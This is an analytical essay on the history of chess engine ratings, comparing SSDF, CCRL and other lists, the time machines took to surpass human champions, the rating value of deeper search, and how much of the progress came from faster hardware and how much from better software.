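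The size of the lead is much less certain. If 3,600 were a human rating, the engine would be 718 points above Carlsen's peak of 2,882, and he could expect 1.6 points from 100 games. But the rise from 2,870 to 3,600 was measured entirely in games between engines. Stockfish gained more in self-tests than on the CCRL list, and if the games between engines exaggerated the rise by the same proportion, the human equivalent of 3,600 would be about 3,310. Carlsen could then expect 8 points from 100 games. This is an illustration, not an estimate, and the true lead could instead be larger than 718 points because BayesElo compresses the top ratings.

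New matches between people and engines would do little to settle the question. SSDF regarded matches between opponents more than 400 points apart as meaningless because the results contain so little information. A person who never won could expect three or four draws in 100 games against an engine 700 points stronger, and about one against an engine 900 points stronger. One or two lucky draws would be enough to make a 900-point gap look like a 700-point gap.

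## How steady was the rise, and how long did the crossing take?

The top rating on SSDF's list rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 3,558 in July 2020, or about 54 points a year. The rise was mostly steady, apart from a large jump in 2008, but it has slowed sharply since 2020. Machines took 40 years to go from beginner level to beating the world champion in a match, and 49 years to reach a higher rating than any human has had. Other starting and finishing points give much shorter times.

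### Four decades of SSDF ratings

The table uses the top rating on SSDF's list at the end of each year.

| Years | Top rating | Points a year | Leader at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1993 | 1,631 to 2,235 | 67 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 |
| 1993–2001 | 2,235 to 2,709 | 59 | Chess Tiger 14.0 |
| 2001–2007 | 2,709 to 2,935 | 38 | Rybka 2.3.1 |
| 2007–2008 | 2,935 to 3,238 | 303 | Deep Rybka 3 |
| 2008–2013 | 3,238 to 3,241 | 1 | Komodo 5.1 |
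| 2013–2020 | 3,241 to 3,573 | 47 | Stockfish 12 |
| 2020–2023 | 3,573 to 3,586 | 4 | Leela Chess Zero |

A straight line fitted to the year-end ratings rises 50 points a year. Of the 39 ratings (1994 is missing), 33 lie within 75 points of the line. The top program was 156 points below the line in 1984, 243 above it in 2008 and 164 below it in 2023. Grace also found fairly smooth progress of 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007.

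The series seems to apply SSDF's 100-point correction of 2000 to earlier years too. It gives Chess Tiger 2,594 for the end of 1999, although SSDF rated the program at 2,696 at the time. A chart that mixed old and corrected ratings would show a false drop in 2000. Copying errors are also possible, because Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) relies on SSDF ratings that, for 1985 to 2019, were copied by hand from a Chess.com video.

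### Slower gains since 2020

SSDF stopped at the end of 2023. Its last list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), has Leela at 3,586 and Stockfish 16 at 3,582, with a margin of error of about 50 points either way for Stockfish. The same version of Leela had been the first program to pass 3,600. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) put it at 3,610 after 297 games, but after 600 games its rating had fallen by 24 points.

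SSDF's list probably understates the progress of these years. Sandin (2022), in *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31*, gives Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 15 the same rating, 3,574. Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates engines at three time limits, puts version 15 ahead by 98 points in short games and 59 in very long ones. Strong engines draw more often when they have more time, and draws narrow the gap between their ratings. SSDF's games were slow, so its list may miss much of the difference.

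Progress has slowed on Computer Chess Index's lists as well. The table shows how many rating points a year Stockfish gained between versions.

| Stockfish versions | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12, February 2018 to September 2020 | 94 | 77 | 51 |
| 12 to 16, September 2020 to June 2023 | 67 | 42 | 32 |
| 16 to 18, June 2023 to January 2026 | 15 | 8 | 17 |

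By these figures, Stockfish gained 20 points in long games and 44 in very long ones between versions 16 and 18. Adding those gains to Stockfish 16's last SSDF rating gives a rough estimate of 3,600 to 3,630 for January 2026. That would be an average gain of only 5 to 11 points a year since the end of 2020.

There is no good way to add Stockfish 19, released in September 2026. Banks reported that month that CCRL was just starting its main tests of it. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) rates it at 3,905, but on its own "Celo" (computer Elo) scale. The site set that number itself and argues that engines can no longer be given realistic human ratings.

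### Does the same line fit the early years?

Thompson and colleagues fitted a line to ratings from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 points a year. They used games against people up to 2006 and results from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. Championship results do not always show which engine was strongest. In 2015, for example, Jonny scored 7 out of 8 at the championship while Stockfish led SSDF's rating list. The championship was held for the last time in October 2024, as announced in *2024 world computer chess championships*.

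Ratings rose by 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984, measured from the estimate of 800 for 1957 to SSDF's first rating, and then by 54 points a year on SSDF's list. Part of the later rise came from small computers catching up with large and specially built ones. SSDF's leader in 1984 was the Novag Super Constellation, a home chess computer with a 4 MHz processor. Belle, which ran on custom hardware, had already earned a master rating about 570 points higher, or 420 points higher if US ratings ran 150 points above Swedish ones.

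The ratings of the best machines of any kind show no such acceleration. Mac Hack VI was rated about 1,520 in the late 1960s and Belle reached 2,200 in 1983, a gain of roughly 42 points a year. The best programs performed at about 2,870 against grandmasters in 2004 to 2006, a gain of 30 points a year from Belle's rating, or 37 after the same adjustment for the US scale.

Most of that later gain probably came before 1997, when Deep Blue performed at about 2,880 against Kasparov, although an estimate from six games has a very wide margin of error. A chart of the best active machine would be nearly flat from 1997 to about 2005, because Deep Blue had been retired and commercial programs were still weaker than it had been. The ratings on SSDF's list kept rising during those years.

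The best machines gained roughly 40 points a year from the late 1960s to 2006, and a gain of 50 a year fits SSDF's list up to about 2020. Neither rate is reliable for the first ten years, because the 1957 rating may be wrong by several hundred points.

### The jump of 2008

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for discontinuities in SSDF's ratings from 1984 to 2018, measuring each jump in performance by the years of earlier progress it equaled. It found one jump of about four years, in 2008, and none of ten years or more.

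The four-year figure is easy to reproduce. SSDF's top rating had risen by an average of 57 points a year up to the end of 2007, when it stood at 2,935. Another year at that pace would have brought it to 2,992, but it reached 3,238:

(3,238 − 2,992) / 57 ≈ 4.3 years

SSDF had run its top programs on 1,200 MHz Athlon computers since 2001. In 2008 it switched to the faster machine that added 120 points to the average program's rating, and in the same year Deep Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top. As Grace points out, the CCRL and CEGT lists also jumped at about that time, although neither had changed its hardware, and their jumps were roughly 120 points smaller than SSDF's.

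Without those 120 points, SSDF's top rating would have risen by 183, which is about two years ahead of the trend. SSDF had kept its old machines for seven years, so the hardware part of the jump reflects processor improvements made throughout that period rather than a sudden advance in computing.

The top rating then barely moved for five years, and by the end of 2013 it was back on the fitted line. Grace, writing that year, saw a large jump followed by no progress. The later ratings suggest that Rybka 3 was a few years ahead of the trend.

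The finding that no jump reached ten years offers only limited reassurance to anyone worried about sudden progress, because the bar is so high. At 57 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would need a gain of about 630 points between one year-end and the next, which is almost the gap between a master and the world champion.

The SSDF list also leaves out the custom machines, which may have improved less smoothly. HiTech's US rating passed 2,400 in July 1988. Deep Thought's results in 1989 correspond to about 2,570 to 2,670 on the US scale, depending on the conversion from FIDE ratings. The difference equals four to seven years of progress at 40 points a year, but Deep Thought's figure is based on very few games.

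The time limit also affects how large an improvement appears, and the same change in a program can look like several years' progress on one rating list and an ordinary year's on another. When Stockfish adopted its neural network in version 12, it gained 168 points over version 11 in Computer Chess Index's short games but only 90 in very long ones. SSDF's top rating rose by 44 points that year.

Some sudden changes in ratings don't reflect changes in playing strength. All of CEGT's top engines lost about 200 points at the same time in 2012, presumably because the testers had changed their method.

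### How long the crossing took

By AI Impacts' dates, the crossing took 49 years, from Bernstein's program in 1957 to Rybka 1.2 in 2006. SSDF rated Rybka 1.2 at 2,902 that year, above Kasparov's peak of 2,851 and the 2,882 that Carlsen reached later. But in its study of discontinuities, AI Impacts treats Deep Blue's win in 1997 as the point when chess programs became superhuman, which would make the crossing 40 years.

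The table separates the best machines of any kind from the programs on SSDF's list, which ran on home chess computers and ordinary PCs. Each SSDF date is the year of the first year-end rating above that level.

| Span | Best machine of any kind | SSDF's list |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (800) to match win over the champion | 1957–1997, 40 years | – |
| Beginner to above the highest human rating | 1957–2006, 49 years | – |
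| Beginner to average player (1,500) | 1957–1967, 10 years | – |
| Strong club player (1,800) to master (2,200) | 1976–1983, 7 years | 1985–1993, 8 years |
| Master to grandmaster (2,500) | 1983–1988, 5 years | 1993–1999, 6 years |
| Master to match win over the champion | 1983–1997, 14 years | – |
| Master to above the highest human rating | 1983–2006, 23 years | 1993–2006, 13 years |

The level of 1,500 for an average player comes from a definition that AI Impacts quotes. The other early dates depend partly on which results count. The seven-year span from strong club player to master starts in 1976 because Chess 4.5 performed at 1,950 that year, but Mac Hack VI had performed at 1,820 in its best tournament in the late 1960s. Counting that result would more than double the span.

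The start and end dates of the long crossings are uncertain too. If Bernstein's program played at only 500, machines entered the human range in about 1964, and the two totals fall to 33 and 42 years. If SSDF's ratings were 100 points too low, its top program passed Kasparov's peak in 2002 instead of 2006, or in 2008 if they were 100 points too high.

AI Impacts also estimates how long engines have kept improving beyond the human range, giving about 11 years in its summary and at least 14 in its text. The 14-year figure is correct for 2006 to 2020, the year of the study. An 11-year period would end in 2017, the year of AlphaZero, but AI Impacts does not explain the difference. By September 2026 the period had reached 20 years.

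### Which dates to use

The 40-year figure is how long it took before a determined and expensive effort could beat the best human in a match. It is a poor guide to the machines that most people could use.

2006 is the better date for when machines became dependably stronger. The match results of 2004 to 2006 support it independently of SSDF's list, and Rybka earned its rating on a PC that was already several years old. 2006 is also the date to use for when superhuman chess became cheap.

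The shorter spans suit questions about particular groups of people. Machines caught up with the average player in about 1967, some 30 to 40 years before they were clearly ahead of the champion. The gap was much shorter for masters. Thirteen years after a home computer first reached master level on SSDF's list, a program on an ordinary PC was rated higher than any human player.

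## Why did faster computers raise playing strength so slowly?

A faster computer lets an engine look only slightly further ahead, because each extra ply multiplies the work. With good alpha-beta pruning, ten times the speed adds little more than one ply, and in early tests each extra ply raised an engine's rating by about 200 points. Deep Blue searched about 20 million times as many positions a second as Bernstein's program of 1957, but its rating was only about 2,000 points higher.

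### From speed to depth

Suppose each extra ply multiplies the work by b. A computer k times as fast can then search x plies deeper in the same time, where bˣ = k, so

x = log k / log b

According to Grace, Levy and Newborn estimated in 1991 that an engine needs six times the speed to search one ply deeper. The table gives the extra plies for that factor and two others.

| Growth in work per ply | Twice the speed | Ten times the speed | A thousand times the speed |
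|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (no pruning) | 0.2 plies | 0.6 plies | 1.9 plies |
| 6 (good alpha-beta) | 0.4 plies | 1.3 plies | 3.9 plies |
| 2 (modern pruning) | 1 ply | 3.3 plies | 10 plies |

If each extra ply adds 200 points, the middle row gives a gain of 77 points for doubling the speed and 257 for increasing it tenfold. By this rule, going from 1,000 to 10,000 positions a second adds as many points as going from 10 million to 100 million. If speed grows by the same percentage every year, the rating rises by the same number of points every year.

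An extra ply adds a limited number of rating points because it seldom changes the engine's move. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes a test in which the engine Crafty searched 347 positions to 14 plies. At depths from 9 to 14 plies, each extra ply changed Crafty's preferred move in only about 15 to 17% of the positions. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still changed its preferred move about 15% of the time at 16 plies. At that rate, an extra ply changes about six moves in a 40-move game, and some of the new moves are no better than the old ones.

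### Testing an engine against itself

Ken Thompson measured the value of a ply by having Belle play copies of itself that searched one ply less. In his first experiment, published in 1982, Belle played 100 games at depths from three to eight plies and gained an average of 246 rating points per ply. He and Joe Condon then ran 300 games at four to nine plies, and the average was 217. Tests on two versions of HiTech, one of them simplified, and on two other programs gave averages between 195 and 232.

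Accounts differ on whether Belle's gains shrank as it searched deeper. Regan says they shrank beyond seven plies. Levy and Newborn, as Grace reports them, found a gain of about 200 rating points per ply between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and smaller gains above 2,000. Heinz sees only a slight hint of shrinking, because each of Belle's matches had just 20 games. If one side scores 16 out of 20, the 95% range for its rating lead runs from about 90 points to more than 600.

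Heinz wanted at least 1,000 games per match. He used the commercial program Fritz 6 to play 14,650 games at depths from 5 to 12 plies, playing each opening twice so that each side had White once. To check the openings, he had also played 2,500 games between two copies searching to the same depth, and White scored 51.4%.

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Lead in rating points |
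|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

The value of an extra ply fell by half as both copies of the program searched deeper, and the decline is too large to be due to chance. The shallower copy won about as often at every depth, but it drew many more games at greater depths.

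This doesn't mean the value of extra speed also halved. Fritz ran with its usual pruning, so an extra ply probably took much less than six times the work. If the work doubled with each ply, for example, ten times the speed would add 3.3 plies, or about 280 points at 84 points per ply.

Levy and Newborn also compared the 200-point rule with the record from 1978 to 1989 and found that the best programs gained about 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added. Grace doubts this explanation because it leaves almost no room for better software. Most of those programs were also rated above 2,000, where Belle's tests suggest a ply was worth less.

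### Two forecasts from 1990

In 1990 two groups from Carnegie Mellon published papers with opposite conclusions about whether deeper search could produce a world champion. Murray Campbell was an author of both.

Hans Berliner's group tested HiTech against Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge in its evaluation function. Six versions of each, searching four to nine plies deep, played 1,056 games. As Regan quotes them, the group concluded that a few extra plies could not make up for a large gap in knowledge, and that without more knowledge, deeper search would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future.

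The games only weakly support this. Lotech, the program with less knowledge, gained 232 points per ply and HiTech gained 195, so if anything the gap between them narrowed as both searched deeper. But each pair of versions played only 16 games, too few to show whether the difference in gains was real.

HiTech's record was better evidence for Berliner's view. In a message that Hsu quoted in the newsgroup exchange (Hsu and Cracraft), Berliner said that HiTech's US rating had risen from 2,150 in 1985 to 2,413 in 1990 without faster hardware. If each extra ply added 195 points and took six times the work, the same gain from speed alone would have required a computer 11 times as fast.

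Feng-hsiung Hsu's team thought that extra speed alone might make its planned successor to Deep Thought stronger than any human in history. In *Scientific American*, the team described plans for the machine to examine about a billion positions a second and play its first game in 1992. According to Regan, the team forecast a rating of 3,400 for a machine with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies and extensions beyond 30.

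The 200-point rule reproduces the forecast. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and had a performance rating a little above 2,600. A billion positions a second is about 1,330 times as many, which is enough to search four plies deeper and, by the rule, gain 800 points.

The new machine was late and slower than planned. Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* dates the main design work on the new chip to 1992, the year the team had hoped to play. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second, about an eighth of the planned speed, and searched about 12 plies deep.

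That was two or three plies short of the depth in the forecast. At 200 points a ply, the shortfall lowers the forecast rating from 3,400 to between 2,800 and 3,000. Deep Blue's score against Kasparov corresponds to about 2,880, so the match is consistent with the team's rule. The agreement is only rough, because a six-game score has a margin of error and the US and FIDE rating scales differ.

Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts. But Berliner had doubted only that deeper search would be enough without more chess knowledge. Deep Blue did not test that claim, because by 1997 its team had also added thousands of features to the evaluation function.

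### 242 points for ten times the speed

Thompson and colleagues estimated the effect of speed by comparing different programs. They fitted a line to the ratings and speeds of 31 programs, and the result was

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

The 242 points for a tenfold increase are close to the 257 from the ply rule and fairly close to the 200 that Deep Blue's designers assumed in a planning paper, which Thompson and colleagues quote. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in the ratings.

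The 88% figure does not show how much of the improvement speed caused, because later programs usually had both faster computers and better software, and the line attributes the effect of both to speed. Pocket Fritz 4 searched under 20,000 positions a second. The formula gives it a rating of at most about 2,120, almost 800 points below its performance in Buenos Aires.

As a check, Thompson and colleagues compared the changes in rating from one program to the next with the changes in speed. A tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of only 93 points (standard error 55), and changes in speed accounted for just 3% of the variation in rating changes. They note that this test is strict because it counts only immediate gains, and programmers may need time to make good use of a faster machine.

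When SSDF changed computers in 2008, the new machine had about eight times the raw power of the old one, counting its extra cores. The formula gives 219 points for that, but the average program gained only 120. Grace attributes most of the gain to the cores and to a 64-bit operating system, leaving at most 30 points for the faster processor. Chess programmers on internet forums usually assume 60 or 70 points for a doubling of speed.

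### Why the crossing took less than 60 years

The regression also gives an estimate of how long the crossing should have taken. From a beginner's 800 to Kasparov's peak of 2,851 is 2,051 points, and at 242 points for each tenfold increase in speed, the climb requires

2,051 / 242 ≈ 8.5 tenfold steps

Thompson and colleagues found that the speed of chess programs grew by an average of 38% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes a little over seven years, and 8.5 such increases take about 60. The actual rise from novice play to far beyond the world champions took 40 or 49 years, depending on the endpoint used.

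The leading machines gained speed faster than the average, largely because their builders used supercomputers and custom chips. Their speed grew by about 52% a year, from Bernstein's six positions a second in 1957 to Deep Blue's 126 million in 1997. At that pace, 8.5 steps take about 46 years.

Better programs also raised ratings at a given speed. Mac Hack VI searched about ten positions a second in 1967, hardly more than Bernstein's program had ten years earlier. The formula gives a gain of 54 points for that difference in speed, but Mac Hack's rating of about 1,520 was some 700 points above the estimate for Bernstein's program. Even if that estimate is several hundred points too low, faster hardware explains little of the gain. After 1997, programs also matched the best humans at far lower speeds than Deep Blue's, as Deep Junior did in 2003 at 3 million positions a second.

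Thompson and colleagues give two very different figures for the total growth in computing power used for chess. The first is a factor of 10⁸ from 1957 to 2019, which roughly agrees with growth of 38% a year, or nearly 5 × 10⁸ over those 62 years. Later in the paper they give a factor of only 140, without stating the period.

The smaller figure, 140 times, probably starts much later. Their conclusion refers to growth since 1990, when Deep Thought already searched 750,000 positions a second, and 140 times that is 105 million. Their figures for weather forecasting differ in a similar way, with growth of nearly a trillion times since 1956 in one place and 1.6 million times in the list that includes the chess figure. But a 1990 start does not explain the difference between their figures for Go, which are about 100 billion times since 1990 in the text and 390 million times in the list. Only the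 factor of 10⁸ clearly covers the whole rise from novice play to far beyond the world champions.

### Stockfish 8 at lower and lower speeds

How much extra speed helps also depends on how fast the engine already is. In 2021 the forum contributor hippke tested this by slowing down Stockfish 8 and described the results in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

The starting point was Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3,302, at a time control of 40 moves in 15 minutes on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor. On that machine, Stockfish searched about 777,000 positions a second, or 17.5 million in the 22.5 seconds available for each move. A newer computer, about ten times as fast, could search the same number in 2.2 seconds.

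Stockfish then played a copy of itself that had half as much time. The next match was between that slower copy and one with half its time, and so on for 12 halvings. The early matches had 100 games and the later ones 1,000.

| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | – |
| 8,738,000 | 3,288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3,268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3,240 | 28 |
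| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

The first four halvings lowered playing strength by 97 points in total, and the last four lowered it by 899. That is about 80 points per tenfold change in speed at the top of the table and 750 at the bottom. A single figure such as 242 therefore averages over very different conditions.

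The individual losses are less certain than the overall curve. If half the games are draws, the margin of error after 100 games is nearly 50 points either way, so the first loss, measured at 14 points, could easily be zero. The ratings probably also exaggerate the differences, as Stockfish's self-tests do.

At low speeds, the strength Stockfish loses when its speed is halved is similar to what Belle gained per ply. With modern pruning, halving the speed reduces Stockfish's search depth by roughly one ply. At shallow depths, that ply often determines whether the engine finds a short tactical trick. At high speeds both copies find such tricks, so they probably draw more of their games, as Fritz's copies did in Heinz's experiment.

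The curve also depends on the engine. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, another leading engine, the gain from doubling the speed fell below 70 points above about 4 million positions a move, compared with around 1 million for Stockfish 8. According to hippke, developers test mainly in fast games with a few million positions a move, and nobody tunes an engine for much lower speeds. That may partly explain why Stockfish lost strength so quickly at the bottom of the table.

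### Could a PC of the 1990s have matched Kasparov?

In 2020, hippke used general measures of processor speed to estimate that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486 processor, which was available in 1994. The 2021 study used Stockfish's own speed on old computers, and hippke moved the date to 1997. Actual PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006.

The published figures seem to support the earlier date. In the table, Kasparov's rating of 2,851 corresponds to about 83,000 positions a move. At 22.5 seconds a move, Stockfish would need to search 3,700 positions a second, and hippke lists a speed of 6,200 for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. At three minutes a move, it would need only about 460, and a 386 processor from 1989 searched 1,000. The 1997 date fits only if each move takes about one second, so hippke may have compared positions per move with positions per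 second.

If CCRL's ratings were all 100 points too high or too low, the speed required would change by less than a factor of two, because the curve is steep at this point.

Old hardware adds more uncertainty. Stockfish 8 would need recompiling without newer instructions to run on very old processors. The experiment limited Stockfish's memory, but hippke did not test how much strength it would lose with the small memory of an early PC. According to hippke, the speeds for years before 2000 could be wrong by "a factor of a few". Given how quickly the listed speeds rose between 1989 and 1999, a threefold error would shift the date by about two years. A version of Stockfish written specially for those processors might have run a few times faster, which would make the date earlier.

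## How much of the gain came from better programs?

Estimates of how much faster hardware contributed to the rise of chess engines vary widely. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in engines' strength between 1957 and 2019. hippke ran an old engine on a new computer and credited hardware with only 23% of the gain since the mid-1990s. The two figures measure different things over different years. Faster hardware probably supplied at least half of the gain until about 2000, and better programs have supplied most of it since.

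### Christiano's two matches

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He divided progress into three parts: better programs, faster computers, and programs better adapted to faster computers. The third is easy to mistake for the first. An engine written for a 2020 computer may use a huge transposition table and pruning methods that help only in deep searches, and it could lose much of that advantage on a 1995 computer.

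Christiano suggested two matches to separate improvement in the program itself from adaptation. In the first, the old engine runs on the computer it was written for, and the experimenter measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on its own computer, and the experimenter measures how much power the old engine needs to win. In his example, the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old computer's power, so the program itself has improved 100-fold. The old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to win the second, and the extra factor of 100 would come from adaptation.

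He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result. He wanted the new engine to use no more memory than the old computer had, and to play without knowledge that large computers had produced, such as endgame tables. A programmer in 1995 could not have afforded to produce that knowledge.

*Measuring hardware overhang* had already covered part of the first match by slowing Stockfish down to about Kasparov's level, which it reached at the speed of a 1994 home processor. Christiano still wanted someone to test an old engine on a modern computer.

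### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

Christiano would have preferred Fritz, but early versions could not communicate with modern testing software, so hippke chose Rebel 6, which Ed Schröder had converted. In a first overnight run Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that it was far stronger but not by how much.

For the full test, hippke rented a server from Amazon and ran 18 games at a time, with one processor core and 128 megabytes of memory for each engine. Each side had 60 seconds for 40 moves, plus 0.6 seconds a move. Neither used an opening book or endgame tables, or calculated on the opponent's time. In 1,911 games Rebel won none and drew 18, all of them with White. From this, hippke calculated a gap of 941 rating points, with a margin of error of 63. (The ordinary Elo formula gives 930.)

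Subtracting ratings splits the gain between hardware and software. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 at about this speed, according to hippke, and Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium.

- Total gain: 3,630 − 2,415 = 1,215 points
- Rebel's implied rating on the new computer: 3,630 − 941 = 2,689
- Gain from hardware: 2,689 − 2,415 = 274 points, or 23% of 1,215
- Gain from software: 941 points, or 77%

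The games measured only the 941 points. The 274 comes from subtracting ratings on two different lists, so it includes any error in how those lists line up. Applying the 100-point correction that SSDF made in 2000, for example, raises hardware's share to 28%.

The time limits matter more. SSDF gave Rebel about three minutes a move, and the new test gave it about two seconds. The server was some 200 times as fast as the Pentium, but Rebel had only about 1/86 of the time, so it did just two or three times as much computation per move. Rebel gained only 274 points, which hippke found odd given 200 times the computing power and attributed to diminishing returns. The shorter time limit probably explains much of the small gain, since faster hardware would have added more at equal time limits.

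Some of the 941 points also came from better computers. Stockfish's neural network, worth up to 168 points when version 12 introduced it, took more computation to train than anyone could have afforded in 1995. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge gained this way.

### Two versions of Stockfish

The same post compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor became about eight times as fast over those eight years, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Eight times the computing power made Stockfish 3 about 189 points stronger. Since the two versions are 379 points apart on the CCRL list, hippke concluded that hardware explained half of the progress. If the gap is instead 631 points, as measured in Stockfish's own tests, hardware's share is 30%.

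That calculation understates software's contribution. Both gaps come from games at equal speed, so they measure only the improvement in the program, and the gain from hardware must be added. Adding the 189 points from hardware to the smaller gap of 379 gives a total of 568 points, of which hardware supplied 33%. With the larger gap, hardware's share is 23%.

A second measurement supports this. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power, or five doublings, to play level with Stockfish 13. Processors improved by three doublings over the same period. If every doubling counts equally, better programs supplied five of the eight doublings and hardware supplied three, or 38% of the progress.

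### Crafty, Komodo and Rybka

Robert Hyatt reached nearly the opposite conclusion with his own program, Crafty. In *Final results*, which he posted as bob, he compared a 1995 version with one from 15 years later. He ran each version twice on the same hardware against the same opponents, with 30,000 games in each run. The newer version was 360 points stronger.

Hyatt then estimated the gain from hardware. The old version had searched 20,000 positions a second on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a six-core processor it searched 30 million, which he reduced to 22.5 million because the cores duplicate some of each other's work. That is about 1,000 times as fast, or ten doublings of speed. To measure how much a doubling adds, he halved the old version's thinking time twice. The first halving lowered its rating by 76 points and the second by another 88. At about 80 points a doubling, ten doublings add 800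 points, so hardware accounted for 69% of Crafty's gain.

Hyatt measured only two of the ten doublings and did not fully trust either the 360 points for software or the 800 for hardware, though he thought the ratio was about right. Another forum member raised the more serious objection that Crafty's progress might not represent that of chess programs in general. Crafty had been competitive with the best microcomputer programs in 1996, but by Hyatt's own estimate it was now 200 to 300 points behind Rybka. Adding those points raises the software gain to between 560 and 660 and lowers hardware's share to between 55% and 59%. Hyatt agreed that hardware's lead would then be much smaller. VandeWettering (2014) summarised Hyatt's post four years later in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, still using it as the source for the claim that hardware supplied two-thirds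 of Crafty's gain.

Two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, argued that engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers were faster. Silver tested this in 2014 by running the new Komodo 8 on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a quad-core desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long to search 20 plies from the starting position on the phone as on the desktop. It still won the match 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

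Six games are too few to measure the gap, and ChessBase, which published the test, sells Komodo. Some readers also disputed the speed difference. One said that general benchmarks put it at eight to ten times, but another ran chess engines on his own phone and desktop and measured a 41-fold difference. Even an eightfold difference is enough to refute the claim that the programs had not improved.

SSDF's games show a similar effect over a shorter period. A forum contributor in *Hardware vs Software* cited SSDF matches in which Rybka 3 ran on one 1.2 GHz processor and its opponents ran on four cores at 2.4 GHz, with about eight times the raw power. Rybka beat Deep Shredder 11 by 20–19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II. The next contributor objected that comparing different programs does not show how much software had advanced, since programs had varied in strength in 1995 too. The objection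 partly applies here, because all three programs were fairly new. Grace avoided this problem by comparing versions of one program on equal hardware, where Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points ahead of Rybka 1.1.

### How the balance changed

Laskos's forum post *Progress in 30 years by four intervals of 7-8 years* covered a longer period by comparing successive pairs of five leading engines, from Mephisto Roma (1987) to Stockfish (2017). Each engine played 100 games against the next on the same modern processor. Laskos also estimated the gains from hardware for a single core, but did not explain how.

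| Years | Software gain | Hardware gain | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 100 | 150 | 60% |
| 1994–2002 | 250 | 300 | 55% |
| 2002–2009 | 420 | 100 | 19% |
| 2009–2017 | 480 | 70 | 13% |

From 1987 to 2002, hardware added 450 rating points and software added 350. Over the next 15 years, hardware added 170 and software added 900. A shift toward software around 2002 is plausible, because single processor cores were improving more slowly by then and the chess program Rybka appeared in 2005.

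The totals are less reliable than the pattern. Adding the gains from Rebel 6 to Stockfish in 2017 gives 1,150 points for software, but hippke measured only 941 in direct games against a later, stronger Stockfish. Laskos noticed that his gains added up to 1,870 points, while his estimates of the engines' ratings on the human scale rose by only 1,230. If the later software gains are the most exaggerated, hardware's share since 2002 was somewhat higher than the table shows. The table also ignores extra cores, which the best engines could use.

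Grace concluded in 2013 that the evidence was very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of all progress. That estimate is plausible for the period it covers, which ended before most of the later software gains.

### Why 88% and 23% do not conflict

The 88% measures how closely the ratings follow a line based on speed, not how much of the gain came from speed. Suppose that engines gained 20 points a year from faster computers and 30 from better programs, and that speed grew by the same percentage every year. A line relating rating to the logarithm of speed would then account for 100% of the variation. But its slope would include the 30 points from better programs as well as the 20 from speed, because the fit can't separate two causes that rise together.

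Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that their estimate for computing power covers "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also argue that the link is causal, because engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results. Chess programmers have shown this, but that doesn't mean speed caused the whole rise along the fitted line.

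Their check on changes from one program to the next gave 93 points for a tenfold increase in speed, compared with 242 for the main line. Taken at face value, that would mean speed itself accounts for 38% of the slope. But the check's predictions were typically off by about 1,770 points, most of the rating gap between a beginner and Kasparov, so it is too imprecise to show how much of the gain came from speed.

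Hardware's 23% share of the gain depends on upgrading the computer before the program. It counts what the faster computer adds to Rebel, which hippke put at 274 points. If the program is upgraded first, hardware's share is instead what the faster computer adds to Stockfish. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* found that Stockfish 8 gained about 400 points between the speed of a 1997 home computer and that of a modern one. If Stockfish 13 gained as much, hardware's share of the 1,215 points would be 33%. The Pentium in the Rebel test was slower than the 1997 computer, so the true share in this order is probably higher.

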